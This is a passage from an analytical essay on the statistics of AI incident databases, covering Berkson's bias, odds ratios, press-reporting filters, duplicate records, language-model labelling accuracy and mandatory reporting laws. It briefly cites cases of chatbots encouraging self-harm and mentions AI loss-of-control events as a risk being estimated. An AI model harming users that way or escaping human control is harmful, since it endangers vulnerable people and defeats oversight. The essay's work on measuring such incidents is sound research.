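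The tracker also has severity ratings for ten kinds of harm, including financial, physical and privacy harm, and an incident can score on several of them. These ratings could be used to count how often two harms occur together, but not how often M and W do, because M and W are causes and one cause can lead to several harms. For example, a deepfake scam might cost its victim money and violate her privacy through the same route to harm.

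Researchers also lose information about causes when they record only the most direct one. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and assigned each a single "primary failure mode". In one incident, at a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. Nobody was required to check the alert before armed police responded and handcuffed the student.

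Jiao and colleagues coded this as a reliability failure. They mention the missing check as a contributing failure but leave it out of their counts. A person looking at the image would probably have caught the mistake, and without the mistake there would have been no alert to check. The harm came from the two failures interacting, but the statistics record it as a simple technical error. Jiao and colleagues do recognise that harm to children often has several causes, such as weak age checks combined with missing crisis procedures.

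Some researchers allow several labels per incident. Li and colleagues studied 499 incidents involving generative AI and recorded every failure that applied. Their counts add up to 557 failures, so if every incident had at least one, at most 58 incidents (12%) had two or more. Even when coders can record several failures, they usually find evidence of only one in public reports.

RiskNet also allows several risk labels per incident, but only one cause label. Zhang and colleagues report the share of each risk label separately. Two of the most common are lack of capability or robustness, at about 20%, and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, at about 18%. If these are shares of incidents, both labels could apply to anywhere from 0% to about 18% of incidents, by the Fréchet bounds. Finding the true overlap would require counting the incidents with both labels in the full dataset, which researchers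 can obtain on request.

### The missing deployments

Suppose, with invented figures, that a database contains 1,000 incidents and allows several labels:

| | Privacy leak | No privacy leak |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 60 | 440 |
| No fraud | 500 | 0 |

Of 1,000 incidents, 500 involve fraud and 560 involve a privacy leak. If the two were independent, we would expect 280 incidents to involve both (1,000 × 0.50 × 0.56). Only 60 do, about a fifth as many, so fraud and leaks seem to be strongly negatively associated.

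The same thing would happen with any figures. Write a for the number of incidents with both problems, and b and c for the numbers with only one. The observed overlap times the total, minus the product of the two separate counts, is

a × (a + b + c) − (a + b) × (a + c) = −b × c

If every record in an incident database has at least one of two problems, the two can never appear together more often than they would if they were independent, even if each strongly causes the other.

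The distortion comes from the empty cell. A deployment with neither fraud nor a leak does not enter the database, and most deployments are like that. To include them, we can use the *odds ratio*, which compares the odds of a leak in deployments with fraud (60 to 440) with the odds in deployments without fraud (500 to d, where d is the number with neither problem):

Odds ratio = (60 × d) / (440 × 500)

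An odds ratio of 1 means that fraud and leaks are independent, and a higher value means that they tend to occur together. The odds ratio is about 273 if there were a million uneventful deployments, but 1 if there were only about 3,667. Fraud and leaks could therefore be strongly associated or independent, given the same 1,000 incidents.

Statisticians call this *Berkson's bias*, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946 using hospital patients. People are in hospital for a reason, so a patient who doesn't have one disease is more likely to have another. Two diseases that are unrelated in the general population can therefore appear negatively correlated among patients. The general problem is selection on a common effect, which here is entry into the database.

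Real databases also contain incidents with neither fraud nor a leak, such as car crashes and wrongful arrests. These partly fill the empty cell, but with the wrong cases. If the same 1,000 invented incidents were part of databases as large as the real ones, the odds ratio would depend on the database:

| Where the cases with neither problem come from (invented example) | Number | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
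| Other incidents, in a database the size of the AIID | 460 | 0.13 |
| Other incidents, in one the size of the OECD monitor | 8,218 | 2.2 |
| Other incidents, in one the size of RiskNet | 53,386 | 15 |
| Uneventful deployments | 1,000,000 | 273 |

An analyst using the smallest database would conclude that fraud and leaks rarely occur together, while one using the largest would conclude that they often do. The odds ratio differs between the databases only because their editors happened to collect different numbers of unrelated incidents, so neither conclusion is evidence about fraud or leaks.

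The *Jaccard index* avoids the empty cell by dividing the number of incidents with both features by the number with at least one. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) use it in *From Incidents to Insights* to identify which groups of people are harmed together in the AIID. In the invented example, the index is 60/1,000, or 0.06, whatever the value of d. This makes it a stable description of the database, but it does not measure dependence, because 0.06 is compatible with an odds ratio of 1 or 273. Richards and colleagues also say that their results do not represent all AI harm incidents.

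Even counting the uneventful deployments requires choosing a unit. There might be a million deployments if each is one company using one product for a year, or billions if each is a single conversation with a chatbot, in which case the same 60 coincidences would look far more surprising. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend that analysts first state who or what is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harm to count and over what period.

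### Dependence and interaction in the same number

Failures can also appear together in a database because they cause harm only in combination. Li and colleagues judge that the harm required both failures in cases where an AI system invented information and lawyers presented it in court without checking it.

Suppose lawyers use AI to draft 100,000 court documents. The system invents a source in 10% of them, and lawyers independently fail to check 20%. Both failures occur in 2,000 documents, and only those can cause an incident, so every incident in the database will involve both failures. Someone who took this as evidence of dependence might conclude that lawyers skip their checks whenever the system invents a source, which would put the probability of both failures at 10% instead of 2%.

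More generally, suppose that each incident can have either of two contributing failures, both or neither, and that the database contains every incident. The odds ratio among incidents is then a product:

Odds ratio among incidents = odds ratio among all deployments × (p11 × p00) / (p10 × p01)

The last part is the measure of multiplicative interaction that VanderWeele and Knol applied to smoking and asbestos, except that p11 is now the chance that a deployment with both failures leads to an incident. An odds ratio of 6 in the database could mean that the failures are strongly dependent and don't interact on this scale, that they are independent and interact strongly, or something in between. Similarly, the record of catastrophes could determine the product q × IC but not q or IC separately. With the incident database, though, researchers could remove the ambiguity by examining some ordinary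 deployments.

Auditors could check a random sample of court documents rather than all of them. In a sample of 1,000, they would expect to find an invented source in about 100, a missing check in about 200 and both in about 20. This would show that the two failures are independent, so their complete overlap in the database must come from their combined effect. Epidemiologists use the same approach when they compare patients with a sample of healthy people.

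### What the press reports

An event enters a database only if someone detects the harm, recognises that AI was involved and records it. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the definition of an incident. Mengesha and colleagues describe these steps as a series of filters whose biases multiply. Databases are therefore likely to include dramatic events in English-speaking countries and to miss slow or diffuse harms to people with little access to the press.

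Selective reporting can distort estimates of co-occurrence even if analysts know the number of uneventful deployments, because an event with two problems often makes a better story. Suppose that the invented database contains half of all events with both fraud and a leak, but only 5% of those with one problem. The true numbers are then 120 with both, 8,800 with fraud only and 10,000 with a leak only. With a million uneventful deployments, the true odds ratio is about 1.4, compared with 273 when calculated from the recorded incidents.

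The bias could run the other way for M and W. Mengesha and colleagues note that authorities suppress some terrorism-related incidents for national security. Armies have the same motive to hide a loss of control during a war, so the cases that would matter most for q may be among the least likely to become public.

Duplicates also cause errors, because the OECD monitor processes articles in four-day windows and can record later coverage of an event as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general trends, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

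RiskNet has a milder version of this problem. In a test, its method sorted articles about 351 known incidents into 476 groups. Zhang and colleagues chose a strict rule for grouping because a looser one had merged more than 260,000 reports into one incident. Duplicates matter more when they affect some incidents more than others, and an event with two problems may attract more follow-up articles, for example when a leak leads to fraud and then a lawsuit. If each of the 60 events with both problems in the invented database appeared three times and every other event once, the odds ratio would triple.

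### Labels from language models

Language models now assign many of the labels, with varying success. Zhang and colleagues compared labels from the model used for RiskNet's incidents with labels from human experts. They used the *F1 score*, which falls when a model misses correct labels or adds wrong ones and equals 1 when it does neither. The model scored 0.67 for the seven broad domains. Its average score across the 25 narrower subdomains, counting rare and common ones equally, was 0.37.

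Errors of this kind matter more for pairs than for single labels, because a pair is right only if both labels are. Suppose a model finds 70% of the true labels in the invented database and wrongly adds each missing label 5% of the time:

60 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 29 true pairs

(440 + 500) × 0.7 × 0.05 = 33 false pairs

The model would label 62 incidents as involving both fraud and a leak, close to the correct number of 60. But more than half of those labels would be wrong, so an analyst who read the 62 incidents to learn how fraud and leaks combine would mostly be studying incidents that didn't involve both.

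Allmendinger and colleagues obtained much better agreement. They used *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when two coders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Their main model scored 0.92 against a human coder on 100 incidents, averaged over several kinds of label. Two models scored between 0.88 and 0.90 against each other on the risk type. Those two models came from the same developer and might share some mistakes, so the comparison with a human is more reassuring. Choosing the single best label is also easier than finding every label that applies.

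Human coders disagree too. Jiao and colleagues measured agreement on the primary failure mode with a similar statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, and obtained 0.67, so they treat their findings about failures as provisional.

### What would repair the records

The most valuable addition would be counts of use, because the number of bad responses can rise even as their share of conversations falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that AI systems responded badly in about 2.4 million conversations in which US users raised suicide or self-harm in 2024, and in about 4 million in 2025. But the total number of conversations on these subjects rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a bad response fell from 60% to 33%.

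These estimates are rough because Mengesha and colleagues had to apply OpenAI's figures for its own users to every other company's chatbots. The companies could provide better figures. To study co-occurrence, researchers would also need to know how many deployments had each problem without causing harm. Random audits would help measure this.

Databases should also allow several labels per incident and record the order of events. Preventing a leak that gives criminals the data for a fraud takes different measures from preventing a fraud that tricks an employee into leaking data. For M and W, the order would show whether a conflict led an army to deploy an unsafe system or a system already out of control provoked the conflict.

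A field for near misses would help if it listed which safeguards failed and which one stopped the event, as US nuclear regulators record for reactors. The AIID's "near harm" and the OECD's "hazard" categories cover only whether harm nearly happened or might happen, so they can't be used on their own to count how often a first safeguard failed and a second one held.

Mandatory reporting would reduce the reliance on journalists, but the rules that Mengesha and colleagues describe, as of May 2026, are narrow:

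- The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office.
- The same law requires companies that provide or use high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. This requirement will therefore probably produce few reports before then.
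- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to a handful of developers and covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss-of-control events.
- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similarly narrow and takes effect in January 2027.

Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents. None of these four rules requires anyone to publish the reports. A report to an authority may describe several causes and their order, but outside researchers could not use an unpublished report to count how often those causes coincide.

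US securities law requires companies to publicly disclose risks, but only those that would matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported only 33, or 1.7%.

Rules that cover only serious incidents also preserve Berkson's bias, because even a regulator who received a perfect report of every serious incident would have no record of the uneventful deployments. The AI Act comes closer to providing that record by separately requiring companies to monitor high-risk systems after release, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models contains a similar measure. Both call for companies to collect relevant data, but Mengesha and colleagues note that neither specifies how to analyse it.

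For M and W, the missing count may be easier to obtain than for fraud and leaks. Historians and governments record when conflicts begin and end, so the periods without conflict are known. But there is no complete record of small losses of control, in wartime or in peacetime. Reports under California's law could contribute to one, since the law covers loss-of-control events, but it applies to only a few companies and probably not to armies. If officials compared those reports with the dates of conflicts, they could begin to estimate whether the two coincide more often than chance predicts. They would still need a transport assumption to apply the answer to catastrophes.
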